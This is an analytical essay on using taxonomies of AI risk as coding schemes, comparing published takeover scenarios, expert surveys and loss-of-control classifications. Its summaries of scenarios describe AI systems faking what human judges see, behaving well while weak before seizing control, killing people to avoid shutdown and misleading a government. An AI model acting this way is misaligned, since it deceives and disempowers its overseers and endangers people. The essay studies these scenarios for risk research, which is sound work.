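# Taxonomies of AI risk scenarios used as coding schemes

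## What a taxonomy needs before it can code scenarios

A taxonomy of AI risk is an ordered set of categories for sorting the ways AI could cause harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 categories and sub-categories of risk from 74 documents, nearly all published after 2020. Some authors sort harms by who causes them, others by whether anyone intended them, how quickly they arrive or which part of society they affect.

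Other researchers write scenarios, which describe a sequence of events leading from the present, or another stated starting point, to some outcome. The outcome is often an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. A scenario is a whole future if it gives both a path and an end state for society, whether that end state is good, bad or mixed.

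Sorting published scenarios into an existing taxonomy could show which kinds of future nobody has written about, but it requires more than the categories a taxonomy supplies. It requires a coding scheme, which social scientists use to turn texts into data. A coding scheme is a set of variables, the permitted values of each variable, and rules for assigning a value to a text. Two readers with the same taxonomy can justifiably put one story in different categories, whereas a good coding scheme would let them find out which of them had made a mistake.

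### One scenario, two variables

In an invented scenario, three neighbouring countries hand control of their electricity grids to AI systems over twelve years. Power gets cheaper, and the engineers who knew the old controls retire. One winter the systems, each buying electricity from the others, cause a regional blackout that lasts nine days because nobody on duty can restart a grid by hand. Afterwards the governments switch the systems back on, but train new engineers and give them the authority to overrule any decision the systems make.

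The unit of coding is the thing that receives a code, here the complete scenario. If a researcher chose the single event as the unit instead, the blackout and the retraining would each get a code. A variable is a question the coder asks of every unit, and a value is one of the permitted answers. Suppose the variables are how many AI systems decide the course of events (none, one or many) and who has the last word when the story ends (people or AI systems). The coder would then code the grid scenario as "many, people".

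Even this needs rules. If one company supplies the same model to all three countries, a coder could count one system or three, so the scheme needs an instruction such as "count operators, not models". Who has the last word also changes during the story. AI systems have it in practice for most of the twelve years, and people get it back only at the end. Without the instruction "code the last state described", a second coder could reasonably choose "AI systems".

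Some stories will not fit a scheme's specific values, whatever the rules are. Coders give these a residual value, usually "other" or "unspecified", for one of two reasons. The author may have left the matter open, as in the many stories that end with humanity losing control without specifying how many systems took it. Or the author may have been clear but the scheme has no suitable value, as with a future in which people decide on taxes and AI systems decide on defence. Only the second reason counts against the scheme, so it helps to code the two separately, which published schemes often don't do. For example, the repository of Slattery and colleagues has codes for entity, intent and timing, and its entity value "Other" covers both harms that arise between humans and AI and harms with no stated source.

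A residual can also help repair a scheme. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, used 8,356 generated risk scenarios and 233 recorded failures and incidents. The researchers matched items to the closest category in an existing taxonomy of generative-AI risks, using a language model for the generated ones, and marked the rest "unmatched". They then looked for recurring themes among the unmatched items and extended the taxonomy to cover them, ending with 15 top-level categories and 44 sub-categories. Matching to the closest category is probably the method's weak point, because a coder will usually find one even for an item that fits badly, and that item never reaches the residual, where someone might have noticed the poor fit.

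Categories are exhaustive if every unit fits at least one of them, and exclusive if no unit fits more than one. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, build both conditions into their definition of a taxonomy:

T = {D₁, …, Dₙ}, where each Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, …, Cᵢₖᵢ} and kᵢ ≥ 2

Every object must have exactly one characteristic Cᵢⱼ on every dimension Dᵢ. "Dimension" and "characteristic" are their words for variable and value. Much published work does not meet this definition. Among the 73 papers in their survey of taxonomies in information systems and neighbouring fields, some presented plain lists as taxonomies, and 30 did not identify the method behind the categories. Slattery and colleagues found similar problems in AI risk, where many taxonomies achieve wide coverage by letting categories overlap, while others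 keep their categories distinct but omit some risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used the 24 risk subdomains of Slattery and colleagues partly because they were designed to cover all risks without overlapping. Experts who rate overlapping risks are partly rating the same thing twice, and a risk missing from the list gets no rating. Overlap causes a similar problem in scenario coding, where a story that fits two categories can make a collection look more varied than it is.

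Exhaustiveness on its own is easy to achieve, though. *TASRA* (2023), which classifies societal-scale risks by who is accountable for them, gives the joking example of sorting all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. This would put every risk in a category without helping anyone understand it.

### A list, a tree and a set of variables

A scheme's variable space is the set of all combinations of values it allows, and each combination is a cell. The two variables above give six cells (three values times two). Suppose the collection holds the grid scenario and three other invented stories. In the first, a single AI system seizes power. In the second, competing firms automate their management until no person can steer the economy. In the third, governments ban advanced AI and enforce the ban.

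| AI systems that decide events | People have the last word | AI systems have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ban | Impossible |
| One | *No story* | The single system that seizes power |
| Many | The electricity grids | The automated firms |

A gap is a possible cell that no scenario in the collection occupies. This table has one, a future with a single decisive AI system over which people keep the last word. The top right cell is also empty, but it is not a gap, because AI systems cannot have the last word in a story where no AI system decides anything. Telling a gap from an impossible cell requires thinking about what each combination would mean.

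The gap is visible only because of how the categories are built. Suppose a researcher sorted the same four stories into a flat list with the categories "seizure of power", "automated economy", "infrastructure failure" and "ban". Each story would fit a category, and no category would be empty. To notice that the controlled single system is missing, the researcher would have to think of it without any help from the list.

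The categories in a list can also overlap. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) illustrates this with the economist Albert Hirschman's three responses to an organisation in decline: exit, voice (protest) and loyalty. Hirschman himself pointed out that these overlap, since people can protest whether they leave or stay. The paper replaces the list with two variables, one for exit or loyalty and one for protest or no protest. The four resulting categories are mutually exclusive, and they separate people who leave silently from those who protest as they leave.

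A decision tree is more rigorous than a list in one respect. *TASRA* explains that if the branches at every point are logically exhaustive, the end points (the leaves) must cover every possible circumstance. Safety engineers use a version called a fault tree, in which the root is the failure they want to avoid and each branching point tests a condition.

But a tree usually leaves out some questions on some branches. If the first question is "Do AI systems have the last word at the end?" and "One system or many?" comes up only after a yes, the tree has three leaves, which are exhaustive and exclusive. The ban and the electricity grids both fall under "people have the last word". A story about a single controlled system would too, so the leaf looks occupied and nobody notices that the story is missing. An empty leaf does reveal a gap, but only in a category the designer already had in mind.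 Asking every question on every branch solves the problem, because the tree is then just another way of drawing the table. Collier and colleagues list branching diagrams among the formats for showing an extra variable.

So a taxonomy needs independent variables to produce combinations that nobody planned, including some that a coder can find no scenario fits. Variables are independent in this sense if the answer to one question doesn't logically determine the answer to another. The answers may still be correlated in the stories people write. If nearly every author who imagines a single powerful system also imagines losing control of it, a search for gaps should reveal that correlation.

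Nickerson and colleagues did such a search with mobile applications. Their seven variables gave 192 cells and they had only 15 applications, so most cells were bound to be empty. One of the voids they picked out combined reporting (information flows only from the user to the application), no payment, restricted access and use in a group. To fill it, they suggested an application that older people could use to tell a circle of friends how they are. They relied on their own judgement, not the table, to decide that this void deserved attention out of so many.

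Another part of their method would cause problems if someone applied it to futures. One of their conditions for a finished taxonomy is that every value has at least one object under it. If a value has none, the researcher must find an object or delete the value. This rule is sensible for software. But if a researcher developed a scheme from a collection that consisted entirely of takeover stories, no story would fall under "people have the last word", and that value would be deleted. The variable would then have only one value, so by their definition it would no longer be a variable and would be deleted too. The remaining scheme would fit the collection very well, but it would not have even an empty cell for futures in which people stay in charge. A scheme derived only from existing stories is therefore a poor tool for finding what those stories leave out, and the values have to come at least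 partly from thinking about what could happen.

### Four meanings of "risk"

Independent variables are still not enough if the units are wrong, and most AI taxonomies have risks as their units. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four things that people mean by the word:

- An unwanted event that may occur. AI systems that seek power are a risk to humanity in this sense.
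- The cause of such an event, as when someone calls insufficient testing of generative models a significant risk.
- The probability of the event: the risk that a language model answers a question incorrectly is about 5%.
- The expected cost, which is probability times consequence. Her example is a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations, where a liability claim costs $500,000 on average. The risk is then 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation (assuming that every piece of wrong advice ends in a claim).

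She does not argue that one of these is correct, and for most purposes nobody has to choose, but a coder does. Someone who compiled a list of risks from the grid scenario might write down "loss of engineering skills", "untested interaction between automated grids" and "regional blackout". The blackout is an event, and the other two are causes of it. The list presents them as three separate, equal items, but in the scenario they are steps on one path. The interaction brings the grids down, and the loss of skills keeps them down for nine days.

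Coding each item separately does not produce a code for the whole story. The loss of skills is slow and caused by human decisions, while the blackout is sudden and caused by the AI systems. The three codes don't determine whether the scenario as a whole is slow or sudden, and an average would be meaningless. They also omit the ending, because new engineers with the power to overrule are not a risk in any of the four senses, so the same three items would equally well describe a future in which the region never recovers.

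Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. An ordinary list shows each disruption as a modest social harm, with no way to record the connections that make them catastrophic together.

Probability and expected harm are forecasters' judgements about a scenario, not part of its content. Two forecasters can agree on everything that happens in a scenario and still give it odds of 1% and 30%. A coding scheme for scenarios should therefore either leave these estimates out or record only those that the scenario's author states.

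A scheme can code the links in a chain of events separately and still keep the chain. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this for public policies on AI. For each policy, it records the actors affected, what each actor does (from a fixed vocabulary of 15 actions, including comply, litigate and lobby) and the effect on that actor, which can be a benefit or a harm. It covers legislation rather than imagined futures, but its design addresses both complaints about lists of risks because it preserves the order of events and includes a code for good results.

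### Four questions for every scheme

The published schemes differ so much in purpose that a single ranking would be unfair to most of them. They can all face the same questions, however:

1. What does a coder code with it: a risk, an incident, a catastrophe or a complete scenario?
2. Which variables does it have, and are there rules for assigning the values?
3. What falls into the residual, and is that because authors were silent or because the scheme lacks a value?
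4. Can it represent a good outcome?

A bad answer to one of these questions is not always a fault. Nickerson and colleagues hold that no taxonomy is best or correct, only more or less useful to given users, and that its purpose should determine its variables. Someone who sorts computers by processing power needs different variables from someone who sorts them by how people use them. A fault tree for AI disasters fails the fourth question by design, because it starts from the disaster and leaves out futures in which the disaster never happens. This is not a problem for an engineer, but it becomes one when someone assumes the tree's leaves cover everything that could happen.

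The fourth question is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because a scheme can give very different futures the same value. The two-variable scheme has a value for futures in which people still make the final decisions. The grid scenario gets that value, but so would a future in which a dictator with many obedient AI systems rules everyone else. To tell these apart, a coder needs a variable for how people live at the end of the scenario, with "well" as one of its values.

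## Sorting takeover stories by speed, number of systems and type of misalignment

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, used complete stories as their unit, so their scheme can code scenarios without any conversion. They were confused about how the takeover stories then in circulation related to one another, and they warn that their readings of other people's stories could be wrong. They compared seven:

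- Brain in a box: one AI system very quickly becomes superintelligent (far better than people at every task) in a world much like today's, and takes over. Most readers remember this story from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Flash economy, by Andrew Critch: within months of a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent, divide up the Earth and run whole industries. People enjoy free housing and food until the systems use up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.
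- What failure looks like, part 1 (WFLL 1), by Paul Christiano: society gradually hands its work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, and people lose their influence over the future.
- What failure looks like, part 2 (WFLL 2), also by Christiano: the systems acquire unrelated goals, behave well while they are weak, and take control during a crisis such as a war.
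- Another (outer) alignment failure story (AAFS), again by Christiano: the systems learn to make the world look good to human judges. People patch each deception they discover, until the systems seize the sensors and kill or disempower everyone.
- Production Web, by Critch: systems that maximise output link up into an economy nobody can stop, which slowly consumes what people need to live.
- Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage, by Daniel Kokotajlo: AI progress is fast but has no sudden jump. One system among many buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls far enough ahead to defeat all opposition.

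### Eight cells, one of them empty

Takeover stories are sorted mainly by three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one system takes over (a unipolar story) or many do (a multipolar one). The third is the type of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the training objective is wrong and the system pursues it faithfully, like a policing system that cuts reported crime by making crimes hard to report. In inner misalignment, the system acquires some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

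The three variables have two values each, which gives eight cells. "Brain in a box" appears twice because Clarke and Martin describe a version for each type of misalignment.

| Speed and number of systems | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one system | Brain in a box, version 1 | Brain in a box, version 2 |
| Fast, many systems | Flash economy | *No story* |
| Slow, one system | Soft takeoff (possibly) | Soft takeoff (possibly) |
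| Slow, many systems | WFLL 1, AAFS, Production Web | WFLL 2 |

Five cells each contain a fully specified story. The soft takeoff story spans two more cells because its misalignment could be of either type, so a careful coder would record the type as "unspecified" and not count it as two stories.

No story fills the remaining cell (fast, multipolar and inner-misaligned), although the combination is not contradictory. Several companies could copy a breakthrough, and within months each could have a superintelligent system with a different accidental goal. Clarke and Martin's discussion suggests two reasons such a story might attract little interest. A faster jump gives rivals less time to catch up, which makes a multipolar outcome less likely. They also doubt that the type of misalignment makes much practical difference once a single system is strong enough to defeat everyone.

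That doubt is less convincing when there are many systems. In their account of WFLL 2, systems that happen to learn similar goals can pool their resources and take control earlier. Accidental goals could equally put the systems in conflict, and neither version appears among the seven scenarios.

Where the gap falls also depends on what counts as fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's definition, under which the transition from human-level to superintelligent AI is fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The flash economy takes several months, so it would be moderate. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses "fast" for minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" for months to years, which would make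 the same story slow and leave the "fast, many systems" row empty.

Clarke and Martin call the flash economy fast because they compare it with past progress rather than measuring its speed in absolute time. A drawback of this rule is that if AI progress speeds up, a story classified as fast in 2021 can later count as slow, even though the story hasn't changed.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* also breaks speed into parts. It treats a fast catastrophe as a chain of six conditions that must all hold, with separate thresholds for an AI system's intelligence, its knowledge and its control over the world. A system can cross each threshold quickly or slowly. It might become superintelligent in a week and then need three years to gain control of anything important. With a single speed variable, a coder would have to label that whole story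 fast or slow, and either label would be misleading.

### Three stories in one cell

Clarke and Martin say their three variables are enough to tell the stories apart, but WFLL 1, AAFS and Production Web fall in the same cell. Their claim holds only because they treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree.

Clarke and Martin explain the degree of harm by imagining a "sensory window", something like a huge set of camera feeds and statistics through which an AI system sees the world. Training favours systems that make what appears in the window look good. In WFLL 1 the window is large and detailed, so killing everyone would be hard to hide from it. Clarke and Martin therefore give perhaps even odds that the systems leave some people alone, though mostly without power.

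In AAFS, the systems are judged on a narrower view of the world that is easier to fake. Eventually they find it easier to control the cameras than to improve the world, and they remove anyone who could interfere. In Production Web, the systems are judged on little except output, and human approval plays no part. Keeping people alive then gets in the way of production, so extinction is the only likely outcome.

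When people have a poorer view of what the systems are doing, the point of no return also comes earlier, because the systems need less skill to take control undetected. Small accidents become more frequent or more severe because more of them go unnoticed.

So a coder who records only "outer" loses the distinction between possible survival and near-certain extinction. An ordered scale from better to worse objectives would preserve it, but Clarke and Martin give no rule for placing a new story on such a scale. The coder would have to guess the quality of a training objective from what the author mentions, often one or two examples.

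### What each story has to assume

The first post lists six further variables:

- how agentic the systems are, meaning whether they have large-scale goals and can carry out long-term plans on their own
- how general their abilities are
- how far competitive pressures cause or worsen the catastrophe
- when and how the takeover becomes irreversible
- how similar the systems are to one another
- whether the systems cooperate or fight

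Similarity and cooperation apply only to stories with many systems. Irreversibility has no fixed set of answers, and in WFLL 1 it does not begin at a definite moment.

All seven stories involve highly agentic systems with general abilities, so agency and generality don't distinguish any of them. Nickerson and colleagues' rule that every value needs an object would remove both variables. Clarke and Martin kept them, and noticed that hardly anyone had discussed a takeover by agentic AI with narrow abilities. They invited people to write stories that fill this gap. They did not want stories about non-agentic AI, which counts as an impossible value in their view because they find it implausible that systems worse than people at planning could take control of the future.

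In a second post they asked what conditions each story requires. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, which introduces both posts, lists four characteristics. Crucial decisions are the specific human choices a takeover requires. Competitive pressures are the incentives to deploy AI despite the danger. Takeover capabilities are how powerful the systems have to be. Hackability is how far people can correct misaligned behaviour with short-term fixes, such as better monitoring or adjusted rewards.

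| Story | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressures | Takeover capabilities | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Develop the system, perhaps release it | Unimportant after release | Extremely high, since it starts with nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time |
| Flash economy | Share or leak the breakthrough | Strong | Enough to win after building infrastructure | Perhaps high, but there is no time |
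| WFLL 1 | Automate widely | Quite strong | Almost none | Intermediate |
| AAFS | Answer small disasters only with patches | Somewhat strong | Enough to seize sensors by force | Lower than in WFLL 1 |
| Production Web | As in AAFS, with less planning | Very strong | Somewhat lower than in AAFS | Similar to AAFS |
| WFLL 2 | Neglect violent warning signs | Strong | Lower than in AAFS | Low |
| Soft takeoff | Concentrate research in one project | Race for dominance | Very high, to beat rival AI systems | Too low to align the leader in time |

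Fast takeover stories depend mainly on AI capability, while slow ones depend much more on bad incentives, because something has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years.

The characteristics also trade off against one another. If people decide more sensibly and the pressures are weaker, a takeover requires systems that are more capable and harder to correct. This holds only because every story in the collection ends in takeover. A story with sensible decisions, weak pressures and correctable systems is coherent, but it isn't among the seven because it ends well.

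Clarke and Martin's own account of hackability implies the same futures. If short-term fixes keep working, people can correct AI systems as they go and end up safe. If fixes never work, the early accidents continue, and this might persuade people to slow down. The worst case is in between, where fixes work well enough to build confidence and then fail on more capable systems.

Some of the values are unreliable, though. Clarke and Martin reach opposite conclusions about competitive pressures in AAFS in their two posts. In the first, they infer that AAFS probably needs stronger pressures than WFLL 1, or faster AI progress, to explain why people carry on after so many accidents. In the second, they infer that the pressures are weaker than in WFLL 1, because people put more coordinated effort into repairs. Both inferences are reasonable, but a coding rule should have prevented the contradiction.

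### New stories from changed values

Clarke and Martin then varied the characteristics to produce new stories, and described four of them. This is a search for gaps in practice.

In the first story, they set the capabilities needed for takeover very low. A system not much more capable than its rivals has one strong skill, perhaps manipulation or cyberattack, that lets it subvert everyone else. This story fills the gap they had pointed out under narrow AI.

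In "Compounding Disasters", pressures are very high, decisions very incompetent and hackability very low. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, autonomous weapons attack cities, and the damage accumulates until even fairly weak systems can take over. Clarke and Martin add that alignment might have been easy to correct if anyone had tried, which doesn't quite match the scenario's settings.

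In "Automated War", AI systems control armies and drone factories. They represent their operators' goals well but are bad at predicting one another and at judging their chances in a fight, and they commit to ruinous wars. "Failed Production Web" ends similarly, but from economic causes, as firms' AI systems defraud and finally attack each other.

None of the four fills the empty cell in the grid, because all of them develop slowly. Automated War doesn't fit the grid. Clarke and Martin describe its systems as both outer and inner aligned when people deploy them, but flawed in how they deal with other AI systems, with a further failure that stops operators from standing them down. The misalignment variable has no value for this, so a coder would have to use the residual category.

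Other researchers have since generated scenarios more systematically, though each scenario covers less than a whole future. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) started from the unsafe actions that each controller of an AI system could take. For each action, a language model helped write scenarios in four classes. The researchers checked the resulting scenarios, about 250 in total, but these were too detailed to be useful, so another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types. In one type, a controller stops examining a system's output because the system has always performed well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) has a related coding table, with columns for the phase of a system's life, the hazard, the control action that failed and the cause. Both methods cover failures of control thoroughly,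 but a failed control action is only one event in a takeover story, and neither method codes what happens to society afterwards.

### What lies outside the grid

An expert survey gives a rough idea of how much the seven stories leave out. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, apc (the username of Alexis Carlier) and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied (56%). They asked the researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

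| Scenario | Mean probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence (brain in a box) | 16% |
| WFLL 2 | 16% |
| WFLL 1 | 18% |
| War and misuse together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Respondents assigned about half of the probability to takeover stories that fit the grid. Some of the "other" answers were variations on those stories, so Clarke and Martin estimate that the stories cover between 50% and 75% of the probability, and probably closer to 50%.

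These probabilities assume that a catastrophe happens, for which the respondents' median estimate was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The averages are similar across scenarios, but respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten also notes a slight tendency for respondents to worry about their own field, with policy people giving more weight to war and misuse.

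*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted WFLL 1 only if neither of the other takeover scenarios occurred, and excluded wars that AI had brought about from misuse. In the comments, the researchers still acknowledged problems with mutual exclusivity. One commenter pointed out that the survey's definition of a catastrophe also covered those caused by too little AI, such as a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned system would have prevented. The researchers had intended to include such cases but hadn't made this clear to respondents.

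The results are now six years old, and later surveys have asked other questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 1,090 people which arguments about AI safety they find persuasive, and 10% responded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worries them most. That survey reached a different population, and its open question also avoided suggesting scenarios that respondents might not have thought of themselves.

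Martin's follow-up, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, sorts the catastrophes outside the grid, in which human decisions are the main cause, into four categories. War includes conflicts that AI starts or makes deadlier. In totalitarianism, AI helps a bad value system gain absolute control. Decay covers growing fragility, for example through failing infrastructure or the spread of cheap weapons. Non-anthropocentric disasters are futures that look acceptable but lose something of great value, such as a world in which conscious AI systems suffer. Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, based on scores he describes as initial intuition.

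Martin assigns the categories with a decision tree. Human extinction counts as war or decay, depending on whether weapons killed people and in what context. A stable social order that permanently limits human potential counts as totalitarianism if it is obviously horrible and as a non-anthropocentric disaster otherwise.

Some of Martin's own stories don't fit this tree. "Catalytic Conflict", a war between NATO and Russia, leaves survivors in ruins, with neither extinction nor a stable order. "21st Century Visigoths" also leaves survivors without a stable order, permanently vulnerable to terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Martin files the stories under war and decay, which seems sensible, but the tree has no branch leading to those categories and needs one for lasting collapse without extinction.

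His "Authoritarian Pivotal Act" shows more directly that the grid has no category for takeovers by people using aligned AI. In this story, a company secretly builds an aligned superintelligent system and uses it to set up an oppressive world government. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a similar scenario in which developers solve alignment and a company's chief executive effectively becomes dictator of the world. Its team put the probability of such an outcome at 2% to 20% if the world avoids an AI takeover. A coder can record how fast each takeover happens and how many systems are involved, but neither "outer" nor "inner" misalignment applies.

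A third value, "aligned", would cover these stories, but it would not distinguish a dictatorship from a good future. The value "people have the last word" in the two-variable scheme has the same problem.

### From takeover to loss of control

Newer classifications tend to sort "loss of control" instead of takeover, and they drop the distinction between outer and inner misalignment. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial losses, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental losses, which include gradual dependence on AI and fast interactions among many systems.

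This suits his purpose of matching each incident with a response. An adversary calls for escalating measures, whereas automatic circuit breakers can stop many accidents. But the tree does little to separate the seven takeover stories. Nearly all of them fall under "impossible" when judged by their endings, and that branch stops before the question about intent. Gruetzemacher also argues that better security could turn an impossible recovery into a costly one, so the answer to the first question depends partly on how well prepared the world is.

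Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. They divided the results into deviation (easy to contain), bounded loss of control (difficult and costly to contain) and strict loss of control (permanent and maximally severe, such as extinction). Unlike the takeover grid, this scheme can be used to compare a minor incident with a catastrophe. However, they left out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, which would exclude WFLL 1, the takeover story with the highest average in the 2020 survey.

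*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into the broader categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It predicts that most real cases will combine them, since misuse can corrupt a system's training and competition can rush a misaligned system into deployment. The categories therefore work better as three yes-or-no variables than as mutually exclusive codes.

### The boundary with coexistence

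A reader of Clarke and Martin's first post objected that it makes the boundary between takeover and peaceful coexistence look sharper than it is. Adding more types of catastrophe can't solve this problem, because the taxonomy would still sort only bad outcomes. The reader argued that the flash economy isn't far from the world in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, and that one probably shades gradually into the other. AI systems in an economy gain resources by providing services that others will pay for, so they have a reason to learn to cooperate. People also feared that IBM, Standard Oil and the railway trusts would end up owning everything, and competition usually prevented it.

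The post's authors conceded in their reply that WFLL 1 is ambiguous and that something like modern civilisation might even continue in it. But they thought outcomes were probably bimodal, with people either keeping control of the future or losing more and more of it. They also saw a specific reason to expect worse than under earlier monopolies, which were not run by power-seeking nonhuman actors. They accepted that cooperation through incentives would work if alignment is hackable enough, and that this could lead to a multipolar world that stays good.

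Bimodality is a claim about which futures are likely, and it may be right. But a coder reading WFLL 1 must still decide whether the systems' goals are undesirable enough, and their decisions consequential enough, to count as a takeover. Even if outcomes do form two clusters, the grid covers only one of them. If the patches in AAFS had kept working and people had prospered alongside many AI systems, the story could still be coded for speed and number of systems, but it would be excluded from the collection because it ended well.

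## Sorting catastrophes by causal path: decisive or accumulative

The speed variable in the takeover grid records how suddenly AI capabilities grow, which is a separate matter from how a catastrophe arrives. In WFLL 2, for example, capabilities grow slowly but the systems take control during a single crisis. Kasirzadeh sorts AI catastrophes by the path that leads to them. Her unit is the existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, and she sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause one:

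- Decisive: superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects.
- Accumulative: smaller disruptions build up over time and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her main example of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people so that they can't switch it off, and uses their bodies as raw material. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event like this, and excludes combinations of events that are bad in total.

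The disruptions in the accumulative hypothesis are mostly what researchers call social or ethical risks, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually separate these from existential risks because their effects are more local and society can recover from them. Kasirzadeh objects that this separation leaves out how social and ethical risks could lead to existential ones.

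### The perfect storm

To trace the path from social harms to collapse, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages:

1. An initial perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Spread through a network. Other systems depend on the faulty one, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
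3. Cascading or compounding effects. Systems build on flawed output and magnify the error, or the disturbance travels round a feedback loop and grows each time.
4. A transition at a threshold. One more small disturbance changes how the whole system behaves, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

She applies this to three subsystems of the world: the economy, politics and the military. Some feedback loops run within one subsystem. In politics, for example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

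She illustrates this with a story called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. She doesn't label the story's events by stage, but most are easy to assign to one.

The story is set in 2040 and begins with local perturbations. Criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors, and companies replace workers with AI. The hacked devices then become botnets that can attack power grids, while automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income falls short because corporations resist the taxes needed to fund it, and the richest 0.1% come to control over 70% of the world's wealth.

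The effects also compound across subsystems. Deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who know they are being watched stop criticising their governments. The world economy splits into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, which impose automated sanctions and digital blockades on each other.

The scenario reaches its threshold when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in healthcare and communications also start to fail. The military subsystem matters mainly at this point, when governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

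Two features of the story make it an awkward example of its own category. Kasirzadeh says a modest perturbation could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest. A coder who read only the last part could reasonably call it decisive. The story also stops before the outcome the definition requires. Recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility, but she doesn't say the collapse happens.

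*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an argument that AI could do enormous damage does not establish that the damage would kill everyone or last forever. Kasirzadeh anticipates a version of this objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent.

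### One label for three differences

Kasirzadeh's comparison of the two paths covers three differences, and she draws separate conclusions for governance.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects |
| Spread | Rapid, through all important subsystems | Selective, through particular clusters of subsystems |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual build-up of interacting disruptions |
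| Governance | Central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans | A network of bodies that monitor their own sectors and share data |

She models the central controls on nuclear non-proliferation and the network on how financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She wants both at once because neither would replace the other. The network would have to detect when accumulated disruptions approach a critical threshold, but she doesn't say how to set that threshold. She answers the objection that accumulative risks are too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to develop better monitoring and simulations. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't yet give regulators anything to measure.

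Coding a catastrophe as "decisive" or "accumulative" combines the shape of the causal path and the number of causes in one variable, though the two can vary independently. If a coder recorded source, spread and development separately, with two possible answers for each, there would be eight combinations, and "decisive" and "accumulative" would cover only two of them.

At least one of the other combinations is easy to imagine. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that an AI race could lead the United States and China into nuclear conflict without either country ever developing powerful AI. This conflict could be as abrupt as any decisive catastrophe, but superintelligence wouldn't cause it. Kasirzadeh says her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities, but that doesn't cover this case because the race never produces such a system.

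The variable also leaves out who acts and whether they mean to cause harm. Criminals, companies and governments all contribute to MISTER, some deliberately and some not, but the code "accumulative" covers them all. Later authors have added their own assumptions about intent. Vredenburgh, for instance, describes decisive risks as the work of agents who intentionally use centralised control, which Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) codes accumulative loss of control as unintentional, although the cyberattack in MISTER is orchestrated.

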